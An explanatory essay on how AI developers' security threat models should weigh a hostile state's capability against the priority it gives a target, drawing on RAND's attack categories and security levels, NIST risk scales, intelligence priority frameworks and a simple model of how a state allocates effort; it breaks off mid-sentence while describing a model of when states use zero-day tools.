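# Attacker priority and attacker capability in security threat models for AI developers

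## What is the difference between what a state can do and what it commits to one target?

Governments steal secrets through computer networks, and the most capable of them run many thefts at once. These thefts vary enormously in size, so anyone planning a defence against a hostile state needs to estimate both its capability and its priorities. *Capability* is the most the state could do against a target if it committed everything it has. *Priority* is how high a target ranks among all those the state could attack, and so how much the state commits to it. The difference matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time, because their models are worth stealing and the strongest protections are slow and expensive to build.

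Suppose a state runs two operations in the same year. The first is against a mid-sized maker of machine parts. Three or four people send its employees to a false login page and try some well-known software flaws that the company may have forgotten to fix. They give themselves a few weeks, and if nothing works, they move on to another company. The second operation is against a target whose secrets the state's leaders ask about by name. A thousand specialists work on it for several years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. They look for flaws that nobody else has found, place a recruit on the target's staff and tamper with equipment before it is delivered. The figures for the second operation come from RAND, an American research organisation, which uses them to describe the highest of its five categories of attack.

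The same state is the attacker in both cases. It still employs the thousand specialists when it sends out the false login page, but they don't attack the machine-parts company because they are busy elsewhere.

Real states seem to work roughly this way. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts, reports that even the most advanced states run their largest operations infrequently. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That count doesn't show how large each operation was, but it limits how many could have been very large at once. If all 231 had run at the same time with a thousand people each, they would have needed 231,000 people. For comparison, RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, a figure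 that people quote because it is so large.

### What there is to steal, and how

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model performs well. Training is far more expensive than running the finished model. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. A rival who steals a research idea still has to build something with it, whereas stolen weights, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, work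 at once, with no further research.

The developer also cannot undo the theft. It can change a stolen password, but it cannot recall a copied file or know how many more copies exist. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. RAND counts one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and refers to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

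Those were leaks. There was no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so one would expect no public case even if a state had succeeded.

Before choosing defences, a developer draws up a *threat model*, a statement of which attackers, aims and methods the defences must withstand. Attackers outside the threat model may still attack, but the developer has decided, because of cost or feasibility, not to promise protection against them.

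The unit that matters in a threat model is the *operation*, one organised attempt against one target, with its own staff, time, money and tools. An operation is larger than a technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real campaign typically chains several techniques together, so that a false login page might yield a first foothold and a bribed engineer the rest. Two techniques come up constantly in discussions of state attackers:

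- A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, for which no fix exists yet. Prompt updating, which defeats a great many ordinary attacks, does nothing against it. Each use also carries a risk for the attacker, since a victim who notices can alert the maker and the flaw then loses most of its worth.
- An *insider threat* is a person with legitimate access who steals, or whom someone recruits or forces to help steal. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target. Its experts disagreed about much else in the more exotic reaches of espionage, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

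An insider may have a state's backing. A resentful researcher acting alone and a researcher whom a foreign service has cultivated for three years have the same access, but only the second has a state's money and planning behind the theft.

### Capability, intent, targeting and priority

Security planners distinguished an attacker's strength from its interest in a particular victim long before AI models became a concern. In 2012, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30 Revision 1) for federal agencies. The guide bases the likelihood of a deliberate attack on three properties of the attacker, each rated on its own five-step scale from very low to very high, with scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10.

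In NIST's terms, capability covers an attacker's expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what the attacker wants to do to the victim and how much it cares about being discovered. Targeting is how narrowly and persistently the attacker aims at one organisation. At the top of the targeting scale, the attacker uses information from its own reconnaissance and earlier attacks to persistently pursue a specific organisation, including particular employees, suppliers and partners. At the middle level, it still persistently targets specific high-value organisations, but it works from publicly available information and focuses on obvious positions such as chief information officer. One level lower, it has only a class of organisations in mind and attacks whichever member it finds vulnerable.

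On these scales, the state scores 10 for capability in both of the operations described at the beginning. For targeting, it scores 2 against the machine-parts company, which it chose because companies of that kind are useful, and 10 against the prized target. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to combine the scores, so an assessor need not treat the two cases alike just because the capability score is the same.

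The top step of the capability scale describes a "well-resourced" attacker, but it is unclear whether this refers to all the resources a state has or only those it commits to one target. An assessor who counts the state's whole budget will score it 10 against every target, and so cannot use the scale to distinguish between targets.

The intent scale measures the kind of harm an attacker seeks, not how strongly the attacker wants it. Its top two steps are for attackers who want to impede or destroy what an organisation does. An attacker who wants to obtain specific sensitive information quietly over a long period fits the middle step. On a literal reading, a state that wanted a developer's weights more than anything else would therefore score 5 for intent.

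None of the three scales quite measures priority, meaning how much a state is willing to commit to one target when it could use the same people and money on another. Targeting comes closest, because a state that ranks a target highly will usually study it closely. But five people can pursue one company persistently for years without the state having committed much.

NIST touches on this in its description of *threat shifting*, in which attackers change their plans when they meet a defence. They may wait, try another method, pick a less protected target, or add resources until they overcome the defence. NIST notes that the benefit attackers expect also influences how much they shift. A low-priority target that improves its defences can reasonably hope that attackers will go elsewhere, but if the target is a top priority, the same improvement may only bring more attackers. Priority therefore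 affects the later stages of an operation as much as its opening budget, and a developer cannot judge the eventual size of an attack from its first weeks.

### What national rankings measure

People who call a state "capable" often have a ranking in mind. One of the best known is the *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), written for the Belfer Center at Harvard. It ranks 30 states using 29 indicators of capability and an assessment of each state's intent. The intent assessment is based on national strategies, rhetoric and the cyber operations that others had attributed to the state. The United States came first, followed by China, Russia, the United Kingdom and Australia.

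The index covers far more than breaking into networks. Voo and colleagues scored states on eight objectives, including watching domestic groups, strengthening national defences, growing a technology industry and shaping international technical standards. A state can rise in the ranking by publishing strategies and sending delegates to standards meetings. That is reasonable because they set out to study national power as a whole, but a company can learn little from the index about who might break into its networks.

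By its own account, the index does not measure technical capability or the sophistication of attacks, and the 2020 edition gave a crude attack the same score as a highly sophisticated one. Its creators judged that public data could not support a finer measure. They added that even a good measure of complexity would not show what an attacker can do, because the complexity of an operation depends on what its objective demands. For example, a state that achieves its objective with a fake login page may be capable of more complex attacks.

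Some of the changes in the table show that rank is only loosely tied to danger. Vietnam rose from 20th in 2020 to 8th in 2022 while its capability held steady, because its ranking for intent went from 16th to 3rd. Iran rose from 22nd to 10th, partly because the new edition added making money by cyber means to the objectives it scored. Israel ranks 19th, below Spain and New Zealand. Voo and colleagues suspect that Israel, like China, Iran and North Korea, conceals what it can do, and they accept that a secretive state will rank too low.

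SecureWorld's *Top Countries in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the National Cyber Security Index as using 49 indicators to compare how well more than 100 countries are prepared to defend themselves. The index therefore provides hardly any evidence about their attacks.

Better data would fix some of these faults but not the main one, which is that a national score gives one number per state, while the state runs operations of every size. Even a perfect index would show a developer only the most a state could do. The machine-parts company and the prized target would get the same number from it, although they would face quite different attacks over a year.

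### "Can it withstand a nation-state?"

Public argument about AI security tends to centre on this question. In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of protection. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarised the third level as enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor". Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

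If the reported levels are right, Rosen's conclusion holds however one reads "nation-state". The reading matters when someone asks what security would be enough, because both RAND levels above the third concern states. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading agencies, with budgets of up to $10 million. The fifth covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most, with budgets of up to $1 billion. A developer might truthfully say that it could withstand the smaller kind of operation but not the larger, even with the same country behind both. Developers already make similar distinctions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard that covers state-sponsored programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques.

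The number of attempts also matters. RAND's estimates of attacker capability are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher where many operations are likely. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten attempts with a one-in-ten chance each, that is about 65%. A developer could therefore stop most small operations and still lose its weights to one of them, even if no state was ever interested enough to mount a large one.

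A usable version of the question is roughly whether a developer can withstand an operation of a given size, from a given state, as often as that state is likely to try. The state's capability limits the size of the operation, and the priority it gives the target decides the size within that limit. Priority is harder for the developer to judge, because a state's capability leaves at least some public traces, while its list of targets is secret and can change without notice. This is a reason to plan for the most a state could do. But preparing for a billion-dollar operation that may never come is expensive, and almost every organisation sensibly declines to pay for it. Should an AI developer base its protection on what the most capable states could do to it, or on what they are likely to commit?

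## How do RAND's categories separate routine from top-priority operations?

RAND classifies operations rather than attackers. It describes five imaginary teams, from a lone amateur to a thousand specialists, and assigns each operation to the category of the smallest team that could roughly match it. It calls these categories *operational capacities* and numbers them OC1 to OC5.

| Category | People | Time | Budget ceiling | What they start with | Frequency |
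|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Not stated |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Not stated |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources | Not stated |
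| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | The most capable states can run more than 100 a year |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | A handful |

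OC4 is a *routine operation* by a leading agency, and OC5 is a *top-priority operation* by one. Both definitions include hackers as well as people who work in human intelligence (recruiting and handling sources) and physical operations.

The most capable states appear in both categories, so a developer cannot tell which category an attack belongs to just by identifying the state behind it.

Priority also affects placement lower in the table. Many world-renowned criminal groups belong in OC3, but capable hacker groups belong in OC2 when their attacks are untargeted or low-priority. A state operation can also rank this low. The operation against the machine-parts company, with three or four people working for a few weeks, would fall somewhere between OC2 and OC3 by headcount and time, although its staff could use a state's infrastructure. OC4 operations are routine only in the sense that leading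 agencies run them often. Each still takes roughly a hundred people working for a year on one target, and most companies will never face one.

### A hundred operations for the price of one

A routine state operation has a budget ceiling 10 times that of a crime syndicate and one hundredth that of a top-priority operation. In budget, it is therefore much closer to a criminal operation than to the largest one the same state could mount.

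That comparison overstates the criminals' relative strength, because the budget covers only spending on the operation itself. A state agency starts with tools and access it has already paid for. RAND warans against pricing an attack by what its tools would cost to buy or develop, for example $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A state that already has such a flaw and can use it in several operations spends far less on each one.

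Staff account for only part of the difference between OC4 and OC5. A routine operation (OC4) has 100 people for a year, so its $10 million ceiling allows at most $100,000 per person-year. The definition of OC5 gives the duration only as "years". If a top-priority operation lasts three, its thousand people supply 3,000 person-years, and its $1 billion ceiling allows about $333,000 for each. That is 30 times the labour and 100 times the money, which leaves a great deal for things other than salaries, such as zero-days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single flaw, depending on the platform. At the top price, a routine operation could buy four with its entire budget, while a top-priority operation could buy 400.

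At their maximum budgets, 100 routine operations cost $1 billion in total, the same as one top-priority operation. The routine operations would spend that money within a year, though, and would need 10,000 people. Suppose a state runs 100 routine operations each year alongside five top-priority operations that last four years each. The top-priority operations would cost $1.25 billion a year, 25% more than the routine ones, and would employ 5,000 people, half as many.

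This invented state would spend a total of $2.25 billion a year. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, not counting training, so the United States could afford this even without the intelligence agencies' own money. RAND also cites an allegation, from press coverage of a defector, that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. One top-priority operation at the cost ceiling, spread over four years, would take between a third and two-thirds of that annual spending. These costs are ceilings, and an operation could cost much less and still count as OC5, but they suggest why RAND reserves the category for the world's most capable states.

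### Spending as a stand-in for priority

The word "priority" appears in the title of OC5 and in the examples that follow the definition, but the definition concerns people, time, money, expertise and infrastructure. RAND tells readers to treat each title as an intuitive example that the definition supersedes.

Taken strictly, OC5 covers any operation clearly larger than OC4. An operation with 300 people and $50 million would qualify, even if a rich state ran dozens of them a year and thought none of them especially important. Many such operations could fall between $10 million and $1 billion. RAND accepts that its categories are thresholds along a continuum rather than distinct groups.

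The categories therefore measure priority indirectly, through what a state spends. High spending is good evidence of high priority, since a state is unlikely to spend a billion dollars on a target it hardly cares about. But a small operation can also be a high priority if its objective takes few resources to achieve, so a developer that has seen only small attacks can't conclude that any state considers it a low priority.

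The single scale also fits insiders poorly. Attackers differ in funding, skill, numbers, access and infrastructure, but RAND combines all of these into one ranking in which each category includes the capacities of those below it. A disgruntled researcher has no team and hardly any budget, but can open files that ten outside professionals might need months to reach. RAND puts both the researcher and the ten professionals in OC3 because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The ranking here reflects the defender's costs more than the attacker's resources. RAND advises finding the category that best fits an expected attacker and adjusting the defences where the fit is poor.

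### What the experts scored

RAND developed the categories in consultation with the 32 experts it interviewed. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and four more used to. Six were information security specialists from national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two studied insider threats. Most of the group had therefore worked at likely targets, while fewer could know firsthand what a state does in its largest operations.

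The study then lists 38 attack methods, such as bribery or using a zero-day. RAND included a method if it found a successful real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that had never become public.

The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each category, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of single numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, rounded to a whole number, rather than mathematical averages.

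RAND also discarded opinions that conflicted with evidence, such as a claim that a category of attacker could not use a method that several of them had already used. This is sensible, but it probably raises the scores, because the public record can disprove a claim that an attack is impossible much more readily than a claim that it is easy.

A score of 1 means that an operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These figures are for a single operation using the method against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. An operation succeeds if it gets the attackers closer to the weights, even if they need other methods to obtain them.

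Three things must hold for the attack to count as a success: the weakness exists at the target, the attackers can exploit it, and they are willing to go ahead despite the cost and the risk. The score is an estimate of all three together:

P(success) = P(weakness exists) × P(attackers can exploit it, if it exists) × P(attackers are willing, if they can)

Willingness to take a risk can change a score substantially, even when the attacker's skill stays the same. Suppose that any agency that tried to plant a recruit in a company's staff would succeed nine times out of ten. If the planners of a routine operation would accept the risk half the time, the combined chance is 45%, which is a score of 3. If the planners of a top-priority operation would accept it 95% of the time, the chance is about 86%, which is a score of 5.

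The numbers in that example are invented, except that 3 and 5 are the scores RAND gives OC4 and OC5 for placing a candidate in a job. The scores don't separate skill from willingness. Skill may well explain some of the difference, since only the definition of OC5 includes expertise years ahead of public knowledge. But a state that runs both kinds of operation has that expertise in either case and chooses where to use it. A developer that lowers the OC4 scores on the grounds that a state would not take such risks for its weights counts the state's reluctance twice.

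### Where OC4 and OC5 score differently

Judging by the scores, extra resources and willingness seem to matter for twelve of the methods. Several of these methods concern the *access control system*, which determines who may open what.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a candidate in a job at the target | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the organisation as a whole | 1 | 3 | 5 |
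| Using access that the organisation has approved | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting staff | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws in the code of the access control system | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Using a less secure alternative way to gain access | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Obtaining secret material that undermines a security protocol | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Exploiting weak encryption or authentication in the access control system | 2 | 3 | 3 |
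| Using an intentional backdoor in the access control system | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding an extra, less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

RAND groups the first five methods under human intelligence, and OC5 (a top-priority state operation) scores higher than OC4 (a routine one) on all of them. The gap is smaller for bribery and extortion, on which criminals and routine operations both score 4. Placing a candidate and using leverage over the whole organisation are out of reach for criminals, but a routine operation has about an even chance of success with either, and a top-priority one is likely to succeed. Both methods take patience, and an OC5 operation has a thousand people and years to work.

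The gap on the technical methods is either zero or one point. There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that routine and top-priority operations differ mainly in how they use people.

RAND reports that the experts' views varied relatively little on digital methods but a great deal on human intelligence methods. The experts also agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The widest gaps in the table are therefore among its least certain numbers.

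The other is the assumed victim, an average company with basic security. A score of 5 for tricking staff means that both kinds of operation would probably succeed there. Against a developer with far better defences, a top-priority operation might still succeed where a routine one failed. The scale stops at 5 and can't show this difference, so the table probably understates the gap between the two kinds of operation for a well-defended developer.

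The scores may also be too low in general. RAND assumes that states use methods nobody outside has discovered, and it notes that most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years. Its analysis mostly concerns a foreign state working in secret, but weights are considerably harder to protect when a developer's own government uses its powers against organisations on its soil. The scores also date from mid-2024, so they don't reflect any later change that AI has made to the cost of expert attacks.

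Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated much of the exercise in 2025 with 20 experts, this time for the theft of research ideas. They kept the five categories unchanged, including the dollar figures. Their experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level, even for the amateurs in OC1, whereas RAND's experts had given amateurs the lowest possible score on all five human methods for stealing weights. This makes sense because a researcher can give away an idea in a conversation, but not a terabyte of weights. The size of an operation seems to matter more for stealing weights than for stealing ideas.

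### From categories to security levels

RAND defines five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should withstand most operations in the category with the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks, a rough minimum for each level, and not as a compliance standard.

RAND used the feasibility scores to help decide which security level each measure belongs to. It places a measure against a particular attack method at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. For example, criminals and insiders (OC3) score 4 for bribery, so a programme against insider threats is part of SL3. Placing a candidate scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so by this rule any measure aimed specifically at planted staff would first appear at SL4.

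But the rule does little to separate SL4 from SL5. It would add a measure at SL5 only for a method that scores 1 for OC4 and higher for OC5, and none of the twelve methods above does. A rise from 3 to 5 has no effect. RAND also consulted its experts repeatedly about the benchmarks to account for redundancy and interactions between measures, and much of the difference between the top two levels seems to come from those consultations.

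| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of weights | A separate server or data centre with a few controlled connections; hardware limits how much data can leave | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
| Hardware | Every outside connection passes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Also, mathematical proof that key components work correctly, and frequent inspections for drill holes and replaced cables |
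| Suppliers | Only reviewed and trusted applications; checks on where software comes from | Software and hardware made in-house or recommended by extremely reliable sources, such as national security agencies |
| Staff | Screening and monitoring comparable to the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, for those with direct access to the weights | Also, nobody works on the system alone, and executives and staff who handle sensitive material have personal protection |
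| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

Many SL5 measures respond to attacks on people. RAND recommends guards and counterintelligence support for key staff to make it harder for attackers to threaten or extort them. Nobody may work alone, so recruiting one person is not enough. SL4 provides some of this protection by requiring further approval before any individual or pair can reach the protected equipment.

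At SL4, the security team has about 100 people or more, at least ten of whom have direct experience of state-level attackers. That happens to match the hundred attackers in OC4, although those attackers work for only one year and the developer needs its defenders every year. RAND does not raise the number at SL5, where there may be a thousand attackers. It adds a team that looks for zero-days in the developer's own systems, but it mainly tries to reduce the attack surface.

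### Limits on what can leave

The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, so a defender can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. At SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits the total yearly output of all connections to a small share of the size of the weights, such as 5%, though it says more research is needed to set the figure. At 5%, an attacker who controlled every connection would need 20 years to copy the whole file.

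The thief may not need the whole file, however. RAND notes that a model still works decently when each weight is shortened to four bits, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful content is no more than a tenth of the file and to set the limit accordingly. If a developer instead allowed 5% of the full size to leave each year, a thief could take the useful tenth in two years. A one-year routine operation would get half of it, but a top-priority operation could run long enough to get all of it.

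At SL5, RAND keeps the SL4 limit on continuous connections and also allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the completely isolated network by any form of communication, including discs and paper. This allowance comes to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of the weights of a one-terabyte model and equals the SL4 limit only for a model of 12 terabytes. Several people must approve each transfer, and the storage device must be too small to hold 1% of the weights. The safety of the allowance thus depends heavily on these reviewers, who are the kind of people a top-priority operation would try to recruit.

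A completely isolated network can't serve customers over the internet. To serve them, RAND proposes sealed devices that hold the weights, run the model and have no means of giving the weights out. RAND knew of no such device and left many design questions open, including how to copy weights between devices when demand grows. Parts of SL4 would also be hard to meet. It requires audits of all the hardware in use, and RAND singles out network cards and GPUs, the chips that run AI models, as particularly hard to audit. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so much other code.

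### Four layers and eight

SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. RAND calls layers independent if defenders believe that each would hold even after attackers had completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

A simple model shows what the doubling might achieve. If attackers have a probability *q* of defeating each layer, and success against one layer does not help with the next, their chance of getting through *n* layers is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Attackers with a 50% chance at each layer get through four layers about 6% of the time. A top-priority operation with a 70% chance at each layer gets through four layers about 24% of the time, and doubling the layers to eight brings that back down to about 6%.

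Adding layers is not enough to stop a much stronger operation. One with a 90% chance of defeating each layer would get through eight of them 43% of the time, and reducing that to 6% would take about 27 layers. The other measures at SL5 therefore have to make each layer harder to defeat. Real layers are also less independent than the model assumes. One recruited engineer may know how several of them work, and OC5 scores highest on recruitment.

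### A weaker promise

RAND defines systems at the first four levels as ones that "can likely thwart" the operations they are meant to stop. For SL5, it uses the much weaker wording that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. This means only that someone could defend the claim, not that the system will probably work.

The caution is well founded. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would likely require help from national security agencies. It also judged that ordinary commercial products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed about whether SL4 and SL5 were necessary, and about whether SL5 would work at all.

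A developer that moved from SL4 to SL5 would accept far more disruption for protection that is less certain. But if it is one of the few top-priority targets, SL4 offers no assurance against the operation that matters most.

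## How does a state decide how much to spend on one target?

Both money and the supply of skilled people limit a state's largest operations. A state that can afford several at once may still struggle to find enough people with the rare skills they need, and it can move them from other targets only by setting back its work there. For a rich state, attacking one target therefore mainly means giving up what the same people and tools could have stolen elsewhere.

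### What runs short

According to RAND, the largest state operations have dedicated teams that tailor their research and methods to a single organisation. Much of that work is useless against other organisations. A specialist who has spent two years learning how one company controls access to its servers knows little about how another company does it. Language skills are also hard to transfer, since an officer who reads engineers' private messages in Korean can't take over a case in Persian.

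Ordinary government pay doesn't always attract technical specialists either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff faster. It also orders a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on. The memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI, not espionage, but an agency that wanted to steal and run a frontier model would seek some of the same people.

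Recruited insiders are even scarcer, and a state can't reassign them, because someone who works for one developer can't help against another, however urgent the second becomes. A large budget also doesn't guarantee an intelligence service that recruits well. In The Cipher Brief's *The Consequences of Eroding Human Intelligence Collection* (2016), a 31-year veteran of the CIA complained that the American services were losing their core mission and values, though that is one person's opinion and a decade old.

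An agency may also have tools that nobody outside it knows about, such as exploits for zero-day flaws. *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that mature intelligence agencies still mostly use flaws that are already public. This makes sense if zero-days are too valuable to use on a target that an agency can break into through an old flaw.

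The last shortage is of other governments' tolerance, and more money does little to relieve it. Governments expect to be spied on, but they will accept only a limited amount. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) recounts how industrial espionage, once widely detected, turned American officials against the Chinese government, until the US National Security Adviser said in 2013 that resolving cyber security issues would be "key to the future" of relations between the two countries. A state might accept a crisis of that kind to get something it badly wants, but it would be foolish to accept one for the drawings of a machine part.

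### How the United States ranks its targets

American agencies settle these trade-offs using the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, rather than one operation at a time. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence.

The system centres on a grid, with intelligence topics along one side and countries and organisations along the other. *REMINDER* (2003), an internal National Security Agency newsletter published when the system began, explained that each pairing of a topic with a target receives a priority from 1 to 5, with 1 the highest. The same topic can therefore rank near the top for one country and near the bottom for its neighbour.

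The president and the National Security Advisor choose the top tier of priorities. For the rest, cabinet departments and the agencies submit requests, experts on each topic weigh them against each other, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, approves the result. Under ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, the January 2021 directive that governs this process, every request to collect intelligence must carry a code from the framework. A board considers how best to use the means of collection, and the priorities inform budgets. An earlier version, ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007), more bluntly directed agencies to allocate their resources consistently with the priorities.

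A ranking can change quickly. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-12* (2022), senior officials update the president's list at least every two years, but in a crisis the Director can raise any item to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time.

The directive also requires officials to weigh the value of intelligence against the risk that the priorities themselves become known. According to FAS, the 2015 version further required them to consider how the exposure of electronic spying would affect foreign policy, commercial interests and international agreements. The 2021 version dropped that wording, although the presidential directive behind it was still in force at the time. Political tolerance has therefore been part of the formal process, at least on paper.

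The framework ranks topics and targets and leaves agencies to work out how to pursue them. It does not set a budget for each operation. A Priority 1 question might be cheap to answer, and no public document converts a rank into staff or dollars. A company may appear in the grid only as part of a topic, such as a country's AI industry, rather than by name. That topic has evidently become a higher priority in Washington. In June 2026 the White House told the Director to prioritise collection on foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness, without naming any companies. Other states may use quite different procedures, but any state with more targets than good teams has to rank its targets somehow.

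### A simple model of the choice

A small model can illustrate how a ranking might turn into spending. The numbers are invented, and real agencies surely don't plan this neatly.

Each target has a value *v* to the state and a defence *d*. An attack with effort *e* succeeds with probability *e*/(*e* + *d*). Effort equal to the defence gives an even chance of success, and each extra unit of effort raises the probability by less than the one before. The state divides a fixed budget of effort among its targets to maximise the total expected value, which is the sum of *v* × *e*/(*e* + *d*) over all targets.

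One more unit of effort against a target adds about *vd*/(*e* + *d*)<sup>2</sup> to that total. If the next unit would add more against one target than against another, the state should move effort across. It stops when the last unit brings the same return everywhere it attacks. Call that return λ. Setting *vd*/(*e* + *d*)<sup>2</sup> equal to λ and solving for effort gives

*e* = √(*vd*/λ) − *d*

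or zero where this is negative. The first unit of effort against an untouched target returns *v*/*d*, so a target for which *v*/*d* is below λ gets nothing. One can read λ as a measure of how busy the state is. When its teams have many good things to do, λ is high and only attractive targets are worth their time.

Suppose a state has a budget of 100 and three targets, each with a defence of 10: a parts maker worth 20 to the state, a shipping company worth 100, and a prized target worth 2,000. The table shows the effort the state spends on each, with the chance of success in brackets, first for these numbers and then with one number changed at a time.

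| Case | Parts maker | Shipping company | Prized target | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 (0%) | 12 (54%) | 88 (90%) | 2.1 |
| Parts maker's value rises to 2,000 | 48 (83%) | 3 (24%) | 48 (83%) | 5.9 |
| State's budget doubles to 200 | 7 (42%) | 29 (74%) | 164 (94%) | 0.7 |
| Prized target's defence rises to 100 | 0 (0%) | 4 (28%) | 96 (49%) | 5.2 |

In the original case, the state ignores the parts maker because a first unit of effort there would return 20/10 = 2, slightly less than the 2.1 it gets elsewhere.

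Now suppose the parts maker wins a contract for a component that the state badly wants, and its value to the state rises to 2,000. The state's effort against it rises from 0 to about 48 units, and the company's chance of loss rises from zero to 83%, even though the state has no more people or money than before. If the values had stayed the same, doubling the state's budget would have directed only 7 units of effort at the parts maker, and reaching 48 would have required more than seven times the original budget. A company that watches only for increases in a state's capability could miss the change that most affects its own risk.

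In the last row, the prized target makes its defence ten times as strong, and its chance of loss falls from about 0.90 to 0.49. But the state also moves people from the shipping company to the prized target, raising its effort there from 88 to about 96. As long as an attack is more likely than not to succeed, a stronger defence makes each extra unit of effort worth more to the attacker. Further defence starts to reduce the attacker's effort only once the chance of success falls below one half.

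The defence needed to make the state give up also depends on the target's value. The shipping company could do this by raising its defence from 10 to about 60, but the prized target would need about 13,750. NIST's observation that some attackers respond to a defence by adding resources, while others move to other targets, follows from the same arithmetic.

A rise in a target's value draws more effort whenever extra effort has diminishing returns, but the exact numbers depend on the formula. The model also assumes that the state knows every target's value and defences, and that effort is interchangeable between targets. Real staff and insiders are harder to reassign, so a state that suddenly cared about the parts maker would probably take months or years to raise its effort there from 0 to 48.

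### Why states hold good tools back

A state that uses a zero-day risks losing it, but keeping it is risky too, since somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. Axelrod and Iliev, at the University of Michigan, built a mathematical model of when to stop waiting. It concerns a state that holds some means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers, which can include an insider as well as software. The choice turns on these quantities:

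- *Stealth* (*S*) is the probability that the tool will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- *Persistence* (*P*) is the probability that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone.
- The *stakes* (*s*) are what the state would gain by using it now. The state knows today's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely each level is.

The best policy is to wait until the stakes reach some threshold *T*. Under that policy, the tool is worth

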